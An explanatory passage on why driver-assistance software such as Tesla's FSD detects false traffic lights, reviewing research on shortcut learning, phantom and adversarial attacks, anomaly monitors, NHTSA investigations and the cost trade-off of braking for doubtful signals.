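This was not quite true of the traffic-light feature, which already used map data to support its cameras. Version 10.69 extended the use of map data with coarse maps. But Karpathy had objected to detailed laser maps, and a car needs much less detail to know that it is on a highway without traffic lights.

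Tesla may have relied on more local preparation for its public demonstrations, including the robotaxi pilot it launched in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. In May 2026 Reuters reported, citing four former employees, that staff had worked long hours before these events to map routes and train the software on particular hazards. The former employees said this took too much labour to do on a broad scale. Tesla did not respond to detailed questions from Reuters.

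If the former employees are right, a flawless drive in Austin is poor evidence of how FSD would treat an unusual light elsewhere. Staff could have found the misleading signs and lights along the route beforehand and trained the software to ignore them. That would be a reasonable safety measure, but Tesla said its approach avoided this kind of local work.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses more kinds of sensor than Tesla. According to Contrary Research, Waymo's fifth-generation car has 29 cameras, six radar sensors and five laser scanners, while a Tesla has eight cameras. Laser scanners and detailed maps help with false traffic lights in different ways. Karpathy described them as parts of the same approach, but a reader of TechTalks pointed out that a car can use a laser scanner without a map.

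A laser scanner measures distance by timing a pulse of light that bounces back from an object. The moon is too far away to return a measurable pulse, while a signal head 33 metres away often would. A missing return is evidence against a traffic light, but not proof, because scanners can also miss small or high signals. The lights on the truck would return a pulse, but their distance would stay constant as the car followed, which could show that they were moving with the truck. A scanner would help less with a flag beside the road, which is a solid object in a fixed place.

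A map of traffic lights could help reject all of these, including the flag, because none of them would be where the map shows a signal. Keeping the map up to date is easier for a robotaxi company, whose cars stay within a limited area, than for a manufacturer whose customers can drive anywhere.

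## Experiments on objects out of place and on imitation lights

The road cases are anecdotes about software that outsiders cannot inspect. They fit the idea that the cars judged lights by their appearance and ignored the surroundings, but a video of a screen can't rule out other explanations. In an experiment, researchers can keep an object and change its surroundings, or hide the object and keep the surroundings, and check what the network detects.

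### Recognising a traffic light from the sky

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, hid most of the picture. They took photographs that a network classified confidently and blanked out the pixels that mattered least to its answer. What they wanted was a sufficient input subset, a minimal set of pixels for which

network's confidence with every other pixel blanked out ≥ chosen threshold.

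They applied this to Inception v3, a standard network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On average, the network needed only 9.14 per cent of an image to reach a threshold of 90 per cent. The sufficient pixels lay in the sky in example photographs of a traffic light and a street sign, and mostly on the plate and the table in one of a pizza. Across 1,000 photographs, they clustered along the borders, although the labelled object is often near the centre.

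Networks trained from scratch can also learn these patterns. New copies of Inception v3, trained on only a tenth of each photograph's pixels, correctly classified 71.4 per cent of similarly reduced test photographs, compared with about 77 per cent for the original network on whole photographs. People did much worse than networks in a test that used 5 per cent of the pixels of small images from another collection. With ten possible answers, four volunteers were right 19.2 per cent of the time, while the networks were right more than 92 per cent of the time.

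This complicates the explanation that false traffic lights come from a lack of context, because a network that recognises a traffic light from a patch of sky is using misleading context. Presumably people photograph traffic lights from below, so sky and traffic lights tend to appear together in the collection. The moon has even more sky around it than a signal does, so a network that relies on sky would give the moon a higher traffic-light score than a real signal.

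The result does not transfer directly to cars, though. There are only two sky examples, so they do not show how often this happens, and pixels that are sufficient on their own to produce the label may matter little when the lamp is also visible. Inception v3 also gives one label to a whole photograph, while a car's detector has to locate the light. Nearly every daytime picture from a car contains sky, with or without a signal, so a detector trained on such pictures would gain little from using sky as a cue. It could still learn other shortcuts, such as treating anything bright above a junction as a signal.

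Carter and colleagues also found that sufficient subsets rarely worked on a different network. One network classified its own subsets with 94.8 per cent accuracy, but a second copy of the same design, trained separately, classified them with only 25.8 per cent accuracy. Two software versions could therefore make different mistakes about the same object. Averaging several networks can help because they are unlikely to share the same flaw. Randomly deleting pixels raised one network's accuracy on distorted images from 69 to 75 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on clean ones by 1.5 percentage points. The researchers regard both methods as partial remedies that do not replace better training images.

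### Familiar objects in unfamiliar places

Detectors also learn what usually surrounds an object. *Inverting and Understanding Object Detectors* (2021) worked backwards from trained detectors to produce images of what they respond to. These images included other objects that often occur alongside the target, in their usual positions.

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, tested how an object detector handles an object that is out of place. They cut an elephant out of one photograph, pasted it into a photograph of a living room and moved it around the scene. The detector missed the elephant in many positions, and in one it reported a chair instead. Its results for other objects changed too, even for some that the elephant didn't touch. It no longer detected a cup and a book, and it labelled a chair as a couch.

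The team then repeated this with 29 images and thousands of positions. By a fairly loose standard, the pasted object disturbed the detection of the original objects in 20.6 per cent of positions. The figure was 4.5 per cent when counting only positions where it covered none of them. The researchers acknowledge that some of these disturbances may come from the sharp edges that pasting leaves.

Strange surroundings can make detectors miss objects, but the traffic lights that Tesla's software detected on a truck were in fairly ordinary surroundings. They were above the road and ahead of the car, much where signals belong, and trucks are ordinary traffic. A network that has learned only which objects appear together will not treat a truck and a traffic light as an unusual pair.

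Vision-language models, newer systems that take an image and a question and answer in words, show the same weakness. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) asked four of these models 50 yes-or-no questions about whether a certain object was in a photograph. They then kept the photographs and the right answers but asked about different objects, chosen so that the scene suggested the wrong answer. For a baseball field, they replaced a question about a bat with one about a vehicle that was in the picture. Scores fell from 96–100 to 58–61, on a scale where guessing gives about 50. GPT-5 fell from a perfect score to 61.

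Their explanation resembles the earlier one about priors. When the patch itself is unclear, the model relies on what is likely in the scene, so it reports expected objects that are absent and misses unexpected ones that are present. This could apply to the moon above a road at dusk. The comparison between the vehicle and the bat is not perfectly controlled, because the vehicle may also be smaller or harder to make out. In a larger test of 2,000 questions, the best of 18 models scored 79.55, and two ordinary detectors that accept object names as text scored about 72. Extra training on 600 such examples improved one model, which suggests that the weakness comes partly from the training data.

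### Monitors that look for carried traffic lights

Elhafsi and colleagues rebuilt the truck case in a driving simulator and tested a separate program for detecting confusing scenes. Twice a second, a detector turned the camera image into a list of phrases, and a language model judged whether anything on the list could mislead the car. The simulated car stopped in unsafe places, including on a freeway. But the researchers had programmed it to obey any traffic light its detector reported, so the stops are weak evidence of what a Tesla would do.

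The monitor raised an alarm in 84 per cent of the periods when a carried light was in view. It also raised false alarms on 46 per cent of observations in normal drives past working lights, which would make it useless in a car. And the 84 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because a single alarm was enough for a whole period to count as a success. In the drives with the truck, the false-alarm rate was 20 per cent while the truck was out of view. If the truck stayed in view for four seconds, or eight observations, and errors were independent, an alarm would occur by chance with probability

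1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 83 per cent.

The experiment is more convincing when the language model received perfect descriptions of the scene. The model then caught every carried light, with false alarms on 6 per cent of the other observations in those drives. Alarms at that rate would succeed by chance only about 39 per cent of the time. This suggests that the reasoning worked reasonably well and that the weak point was turning the picture into words. A conventional method, which measures how unsure the detector is, caught 63 per cent of the carried lights with false alarms on only 4 per cent of normal traffic-light observations. The simulator's truck may have helped this method, because it was a Tesla Cybertruck, which the car's detector often failed to recognise.

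A follow-up, *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), used the same scenes and compared each new observation with stored ordinary ones. In early trials, comparing the detector's raw phrases did no better than GPT-4V, which can take in the image itself.

Loukas and colleagues used real images instead of a simulator. All four of their language models labelled the truck as an anomaly, with confidence ranging from 18 to 85 per cent. For the flags, the range was 5 to 80 per cent. But the test included no ordinary scenes, so a program that always answered "anomaly" would have got everything right. The researchers had also told the detector to look for a "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights", which an engineer could do only if they already knew about the problem.

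### Vision-language models and working signals

Some recent driving systems explain the scene in words before choosing an action. *VLADriveBench* (2026) measured how often these explanations gave the right colour when they mentioned a traffic light. For red lights at close range, the ORION model was right only 54.0 per cent of the time and called the light green in nearly half the cases. Alpamayo v1.5 reached 87.3 per cent, and an earlier Alpamayo model 72.1 per cent. These figures measure accuracy on real lights, not how often a model reported a light that wasn't there.

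There is less evidence on how often models report objects that aren't there. *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025) found few false positives. On real images without the object in question, the models listed were wrong at most 9 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for people. They also missed obvious objects within 20 metres, so they lean towards overlooking real objects, the opposite of mistaking the moon for a traffic light.

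*Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) proposes a test for objects that models invent, using 1,000 street scenes from Boston. The model is instructed to report traffic lights regardless of position, as long as their colour is distinguishable. This is reasonable for counting lights, but it means ignoring position, which could help expose a false one.

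*AnchorReasoning* (2026) classified more than 11,000 lights by fixed colour rules. The rules were highly reliable for red and green, but yellow was the main source of error. Looser rules found many more yellow lights but also misclassified many red ones as yellow. *TigAug* (2025), a paper on testing traffic-light detectors with altered images, cites the moon case, but no published test seems to measure how often detectors mistake the moon or a lit business sign for a signal.

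### Projected images and a committee of four networks

*Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence from commercial systems. The researchers tested a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, a driver-warning device, with flat images of objects that were not there, which they called phantoms. A stop sign inside a billboard advertisement made the Tesla stop in the middle of a road. In a test on a closed road, a projected pedestrian made it brake from 18 to 14 miles per hour. The Mobileye gave false warnings.

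The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, but the pedestrian was an image with no depth for them to measure. An extra sensor therefore helps only if the software lets it overrule the camera. The same applies to using a laser scanner to rule out the moon. Waiting for repeated detections would not have helped much either. According to Security Affairs' *Fooling self-driving cars by displaying virtual objects*, the image needed to appear for less than half a second, but that still spans many camera frames, and the Toronto car waited for only two.

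*bAdvertisement* (2022), a related study of printed advertisements, states that commercial systems do not take a sign's colour or surroundings into account. This is closer than any of the owners' videos to direct evidence that the systems ignore context, though it concerns road signs, not traffic lights.

As a countermeasure, Nassi and colleagues built GhostBusters, which checks each detected sign with four small networks. The first assesses the light from the sign, the second the area around it with the sign masked out, the third its surface, and the fourth its apparent depth, based on how the image shifts between frames. A fifth network combines their results. Giving each network only part of the evidence prevents the system from relying on a single clue. GhostBusters reached a true-positive rate of 0.994 with no false positives, compared with 0.976 for a single network.

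The test produced no false positives, but real signs could still be wrongly rejected on the road. Even if all 5,108 test images had shown real signs, the true rate of wrong rejections could be as high as 3 ÷ 5,108, or about 0.06 per cent. At that rate, a car that checked 100 real signs an hour would reject one about every 17 hours. The test also covered only phantoms projected on nine surfaces and real signs from city streets at night.

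The team did not test traffic lights, so the table is an inference about how the same four checks would do if engineers retrained them on signals:

| Check | Low yellow moon | Lit business sign | Unlit signal on a truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Weak, because a signal lamp glows too | Weak, for the same reason | Weak, because it looks like any unlit signal |
| Surroundings | Could reject it for lack of a pole or wire, but wires are hard to see at dusk | Likely to accept it near a junction | Could reject it if the truck is visible around it |
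| Surface | Could reject it, but 9 pixels show little detail | Best chance, from lettering or shape | Accepts it, because the signal is real |
| Depth | Could reject it once the car moves | Accepts it, because the sign is a solid, fixed object | Could reject it if the car allows for its own speed |

As described, the depth check receives only the movement within the image. It would also need the car's speed to apply the earlier motion test to either the moon or the truck.

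Three of the four checks help little with the business sign, so the decision depends on what the sign looks like. A sharper camera and a better classifier would help with the sign, but not with the truck. The check on the surroundings would have to reject the truck's signal, and its network learned where signs belong from pictures of roads with the centre blanked out. Without examples of signals on trucks, the network might accept the space above the lane as a normal place for a signal.

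### Deliberate interference with traffic lights

Researchers have also disrupted traffic-light recognition on purpose. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) reviews this work and adds tests with printed patterns. Earlier studies used lasers or light invisible to people, and some made software, including the openly available driving systems Apollo and Autoware, report the wrong colour. In one study, turning green into red worked better than the reverse. According to the review, adversarial attacks, which exploit quirks of neural networks, had been studied much less for traffic lights, and neither of the two earlier studies of them was done in the real world.

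Maps are not a complete defence. *SoK* (2022), a survey of driving-system security, lists a 2021 workshop paper on traffic-light detection that targeted the region of interest, the part of the image that the software searches based on the map. A false position would have the same effect as the positioning errors that caused problems for the research cars.

Work on phantoms has continued. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) includes projected features among its tests and notes that they exploit a model's intended behaviour, not a flaw in it. PhaDe and DeGhost, both published in 2024, are defences against phantoms. *PaniCar* (2025) examines emergency-vehicle lighting, which can disturb a detector unintentionally.

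The moon and truck incidents show that an object resembling a traffic light can be enough to make a car detect a false one, without special equipment or knowledge of the software. Such objects are a somewhat greater security concern than a pattern tuned to one network, because they are more likely to work on several networks and to keep working after an update.

The accidental errors are much weaker evidence of how reliably a deliberate attempt would work. Nobody knows how many cars passed under the same moon without displaying a traffic light, and in both incidents it is doubtful that the car did more than hesitate. The experiments have the opposite limitation, because the researchers could choose the road, the speed and the car. Neither kind of evidence shows how often anyone would try, which depends on motive, opportunity and the risk of being caught.

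## 2022 to 2026: how often cars brake for nothing or miss a red light

The largest official record of cars braking for nothing comes from a US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigation, PE22002, which ran from 16 February 2022 to 29 June 2026. It covered 695,000 Tesla Model 3s and Model Ys from the 2021 and 2022 model years. The closing document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), lists 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 reports from the manufacturer, with no crashes, fires, injuries or deaths.

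NHTSA examined unrequested slowing while Autopilot, FSD or Traffic-Aware Cruise Control was on. It treated automatic emergency braking, which warns the driver when it acts to prevent a collision, as a separate system. In a typical complaint, the car was travelling at highway speed with no vehicle ahead in its lane and lost 10 to 20 miles per hour in one to three seconds. The driver usually pressed the accelerator to override the slowdown, and the car neither stopped completely nor left its lane. A car that loses 15 miles per hour in two seconds decelerates at about 3.4 metres per second squared, far more than in the slight hesitation Jordan Nelson noticed under the moon.

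### How the counts overlap

The complaints and the manufacturer's reports add up to 26,913, but NHTSA removed duplicates and gives a total of 25,900. So about 1,013 of the complaints to the agency, or 86 per cent, had apparently also reached Tesla.

NHTSA also counted 3,547 different vehicles but did not explain which reports this figure covers. If it covers all of them, these cars average about seven reports each, and only 0.5 per cent of the 695,000 cars appear in the record. If it covers only some of the reports, more cars were affected. Either way, 25,900 is the number of reports, not the number of cars with the problem or the number of times a car braked for nothing.

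### Why the investigation closed

NHTSA closed the case without any action by Tesla, mainly because the slowdowns had shown little danger. The cars stayed in their lanes, and the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision. Reports had also fallen, to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The agency added that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect existed.

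In February and March 2022 Tesla released two software updates, 2022.4.5.1 and 2022.4.5.17, to address the unexpected slowing. NHTSA mentions the updates just before it describes the fall in reports, but does not say they caused it. They may have helped, but reports did not fall immediately. The agency had 314 complaints when it opened the investigation, and the other 868, nearly three quarters, arrived later. If the yearly figures count complaints to the agency, about 800 of those came in before 2024. Some may describe earlier incidents or cars without the updates.

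The investigation covered only two model years, so the fall cannot be due to those cars becoming a smaller share of Tesla's growing fleet. It could still have causes other than better software, since owners may have become used to the slowdowns, stopped using cruise control, or seen no point in complaining again.

### No figure for false traffic lights

NHTSA does not break down the reports by cause or mention traffic lights, and the details it gives suggest other causes. Many drivers described sunny weather with shadows on the road, and some patterns in Tesla's data matched the company's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021.

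Some of the slowdowns could still have been responses to false traffic lights. Tesla's traffic-light feature works together with cruise control, so the investigation would have covered such cases, and a driver watching the road might not have noticed a traffic light shown on the car's screen. The number of such cases could be zero or in the thousands, so PE22002 can't be used to work out how often the moon, signs or cargo caused errors.

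The lack of crashes also does not show that false traffic lights are harmless. A car that obeys a false red light should come to a complete stop unless the driver intervenes, and the cars in these complaints did not stop completely.

### What owners film and what they complain about

Viral videos tend to show errors that look strange on the screen, even when the car hardly slows. Drivers tend to complain about slowdowns that frighten them, whether or not they know the cause. The videos and complaints are not a random sample, either separately or combined.

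Publicity also affects how many people complain. NHTSA found that complaints coincided with a Tesla recall, the opening of PE22002 and media coverage. Complaints rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by mid-February 2022. Cars may have been braking more often, but more owners may also have learned they could complain to the agency.

Nobody knows what share of slowdowns owners reported, so the total can't be determined from the 25,900 reports. Assuming each report describes a different slowdown, the total would be about 259,000 if owners reported one in 10 and about 26 million if they reported one in 1,000.

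### What a usable rate would need

The calculation itself is simple:

rate = confirmed slowdowns for false lights ÷ miles driven with the feature on.

NHTSA has asked Tesla for much of the data needed to calculate such a rate, though for an investigation into a different problem, cars that run red lights. *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks for the miles driven each month with FSD on and off, and for the local time, coordinates, FSD software version and map version for each incident.

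The time of day matters because an average over all driving could hide the moon's effect. Suppose cars make 100 false slowdowns in 100 million miles, or one per million miles. If 90 of them happen in the 5 million miles driven at dusk or at night, the rate there is 18 per million miles, compared with about 0.1 in daylight.

Tesla may not know how many miles its cars drive at night, so it could count false slowdowns at night without being able to calculate a rate per mile. In *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European approval of FSD, Tesla says its fleet-wide studies do not control for time of day or lighting because it cannot yet sort its data directly by all such conditions. It should be able to fix this, since a car has data on the time and its location.

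The software version also matters, because Tesla updates its software so often that a rate averaged over several years might not describe any version still in use.

Someone also has to confirm the incidents. According to Stocktwits' *Tesla Buys Time On FSD Probe*, Tesla had 8,313 records of possible traffic violations to review and told NHTSA that keyword searches returned many unrelated items. To find false lights, Tesla would do better to start with the cars' own logs. It could search them for slowdowns where the software reported a light, the map showed none and the driver pressed the accelerator, and then have people check the video.

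### Tesla's tests in European cities

In one European study, Tesla's safety drivers made 611 drives on set routes through Amsterdam, Barcelona, Rome, Paris, Munich and Copenhagen between June and November 2025. Each encounter with a listed feature, such as a traffic light or a pedestrian crossing, counted as a test. The car failed if the driver had to take over for safety or to prevent a traffic violation.

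The cars passed 33,178 of 34,024 traffic-light tests, or 97.5 per cent. Traffic lights had the most failures of any feature, 846, or about 1.4 per drive of roughly 70 minutes. Tesla classed none of them as safety-critical.

Tesla gives a margin of error of 97.3 to 97.7 per cent for the pass rate, but its method assumes that each test is independent. The cars encountered the same few hundred lights repeatedly, so one difficult junction could cause many of the failures. Results also varied by route, with daylight failure rates that seem to have ranged from 0.6 to 4.1 per cent, so the rate in a seventh city could easily fall outside Tesla's margin.

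In Tesla's tables, the cars failed 591 of 24,774 traffic-light tests in daylight, or 2.4 per cent, which leaves 255 failures in 9,250 tests at other times, or 2.8 per cent. The difference is small and may only reflect which routes the drivers took after dark.

These figures don't measure how often cars slowed down for nothing. Tesla counted failures only at the listed features, so a car that braked for the moon between two junctions would not have failed a test. If a driver pressed the accelerator in response to a false light, that may not have counted as taking over. The 846 failures could include cars that ran a red light, waited at a green one or obeyed another lane's signal, but Tesla does not separate them.

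Tesla also reports that automatic emergency braking activated 74 to 84 per cent less often in North America with FSD than in cars that people drove themselves. These figures do not cover the slowdowns in PE22002, which did not involve emergency braking.

Independent testing has not supplied the missing figure either. The Belgian mobility organisation johanna.be tested FSD on public roads and found mostly speeding and illegal attempts to overtake cyclists, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*. Jalopnik's account has no results for traffic lights. But in 90 per cent of the 30 km/h zones, the Tesla's screen showed a limit of 50, even when the system had just read a 30 km/h sign correctly. So the car can read a sign correctly and still not use the information, and the same might happen with traffic lights.

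The testers also drove a Citroën C3, which identified all seven speed limits, while the Tesla got one right. A similar test could measure both kinds of traffic-light error without the manufacturer's help. Testers would list every signal and lookalike on a route, drive the route repeatedly by day and by night, and record the car's speed.

### The yellow-light recall

Tesla's 2023 recall of FSD Beta (23V-085) dealt partly with the opposite error, driving on when the car should stop. Tesla's *Recall Remedy Description from Vehicle Software Release Notes for 2022.45.10* describes a software update with new logic for some yellow lights. The car weighs estimates of how hard it would have to brake, how long it would take to enter and leave the junction, and how far across it would get before the light turned red.

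Tesla does not give the weights, but an example shows how the estimates work together. Suppose a car is travelling at 45 miles per hour (20 metres per second) towards a junction 20 metres wide, and the light will stay yellow for four seconds. If the car is 40 metres from the stop line, it should continue, because stopping would take hard braking, at 5 metres per second squared, while driving on would get it across in three seconds. If it is 80 metres away, it should stop, because a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared is enough and driving on would bring it to the line just as the light turned red.

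This logic assumes that the light is real. If the software mistakes the moon over a motorway for a yellow light, two of the three estimates concern a junction that does not exist. The update could change how the car responds to a false light, but it would not prevent the false detection.

### The investigation into red lights

On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened a second investigation, PE25012, into cars that broke traffic laws while using FSD. Besides running red lights, the cars had entered oncoming lanes and gone straight from turn lanes. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the investigation covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars and began with 58 reports.

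| | PE22002 | PE25012 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Unexpected slowing | Traffic violations, including running red lights |
| Opened | February 2022 | October 2025 |
| Cars | 695,000 | About 2.9 million |
| Complaints to NHTSA | 1,182 at closing | 44 at opening, 62 by December 2025 |
| Crashes | None | 14 at opening |
| People injured | None | 23 at opening |

For red lights alone, NHTSA began with 18 complaints, one media report and six crashes that Tesla had to report under the federal rule on driver-assistance systems. Four of the six crashes injured someone.

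The crash totals exaggerate the difference between the investigations, because Tesla must report certain crashes, while no one has to report a car that runs a red light and hits nothing. Owners' complaints are a fairer comparison. Three of the 44 complaints (7 per cent) at the start of PE25012 involved a crash, compared with none of the 1,182 in PE22002. At the same rate, PE22002 would have included about 80 crashes. This is good evidence that the violations are more dangerous than the brief slowdowns, although the figures combine red-light violations with wrong-way driving.

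In some of the red-light crashes, the car appears to have stopped at the light and then driven into the junction before it changed, so the software had presumably not missed the signal. It may have misread the colour, or responded to a green light for another lane, which would be a false detection. NHTSA has not established the cause, but if some cars did follow another lane's green light, software that better identified which lights apply to the car would reduce both false stops and red-light running.

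Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there, but a fix at one junction would not show how the cars behave at others.

PE25012 still seems to be open. NHTSA first set Tesla a deadline of 19 January 2026. Carrier Management (2026) reported that NHTSA moved the deadline for key answers to 23 February after Tesla asked for time to review thousands of records by hand. A second extension gave Tesla until 9 March to deliver video and vehicle data from the crashes, according to Electrek (2026). NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), dated 20 March, records another partial extension and seems to be the latest official document. In October 2026, La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026) still listed the red-light review among Tesla's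 regulatory problems. NHTSA has not published a rate of red-light violations per mile.

### How sure should a car be before it slows?

A car that detects a doubtful light can make two mistakes. It can slow for nothing, at a cost of C_false, or drive through a red light, at a cost of C_missed. If p is the probability that a relevant light is there and requires a stop, slowing costs (1 − p) × C_false on average, and driving on costs p × C_missed. The car should therefore slow when

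p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_missed).

If a missed red light is 100 times as bad as a false slowdown, the car should slow when the chance that a detected light is real exceeds 1 ÷ 101, or about 1 per cent. The motorway detection in the earlier invented example was about 9 per cent likely to be real, so the car should slow for it. If a false slowdown counts as 1 unit of harm, slowing causes 0.91 units on average and driving on causes 9.

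About ten out of eleven such slowdowns would be for nothing. A car following a sensible rule can therefore brake for nothing repeatedly, and drivers would reasonably call that a fault. Raising the threshold would reduce these needless slowdowns, but the car would miss more real lights.

Better evidence avoids this trade-off. Suppose the software also applies the motion test, which real signals fail once in 100 times and the moon always fails. A failed test lowers the probability of a real signal from 9 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, well below the threshold, so the car drives on.

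But the rule needs a true probability, and a network's confidence score may not be one. If a network gives a confidence score of 90 per cent that the moon is a traffic light, the car will slow at almost any threshold.

The factor of 100 is also only an assumption. If a detection has a 9 per cent chance of being a real red light, the car should slow down only when missing a red light is more than about ten times as bad as a false slowdown. If an alert driver corrects 95 per cent of missed red lights, the factor falls from 100 to 5 and the threshold for slowing down rises to 17 per cent, so the car should ignore the detection. But drivers also correct false slowdowns, which lowers the threshold.

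One of NHTSA's main questions in PE25012 is whether FSD sometimes acts so unexpectedly that the driver has no time to intervene. For example, a driver whose car has stopped at a red light may not expect it to start moving again before the light changes.

### Is it safer to see too many lights?

Business Insider argued in 2021 that seeing too many traffic lights is safer than seeing too few. For brief slowdowns, PE22002 supports this, since NHTSA identified no collisions. A simple calculation shows why such slowdowns rarely cause one. If the driver behind brakes in the same way after a short delay, then

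distance lost = speed lost × delay.

At 65 miles per hour, a car two seconds behind another is following at a distance of 58 metres. If the car in front slows by 15 miles per hour (6.7 metres per second) and the car behind keeps its speed for another 1.5 seconds, the gap shrinks by 10 metres.

A complete stop is much more dangerous. At 65 miles per hour, a car one second behind has a gap of only 29 metres but travels 44 metres during the same delay. Its driver would have to brake harder than the car in front to avoid hitting it. The Model 3 that reportedly stopped under a bridge on a busy highway in 2020 created this kind of danger, so NHTSA's judgement that the PE22002 slowdowns were a low hazard does not apply to it.

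Tesla reports that in North America in 2025, cars using FSD had 0.40 minor collisions per million highway miles, compared with 0.84 for Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features. The FSD rate would probably be higher if the system often caused rear-end collisions by stopping for nothing. But drivers choose when to use FSD, and Tesla acknowledges that its comparison does not control for traffic or weather. The figures also do not show how many of the crashes were rear-end collisions.

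False slowdowns can also make drivers worse at handling real lights, because drivers learn to press the accelerator whenever the car slows for no obvious reason. Suppose a lower detection threshold raises the share of real red lights the car slows for from 98 to 99 per cent. If the extra false slowdowns lead drivers to override 2 per cent of the slowdowns for real lights, the car stops for only 97 per cent of them. Tesla could measure this from its logs, but does not seem to have published the result.

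Some drivers may switch the feature off, and their cars will then not slow for any traffic lights. Detecting false lights is safer than missing real ones only if the slowdowns are brief, and rare enough that drivers still look for a real signal before they press the accelerator.
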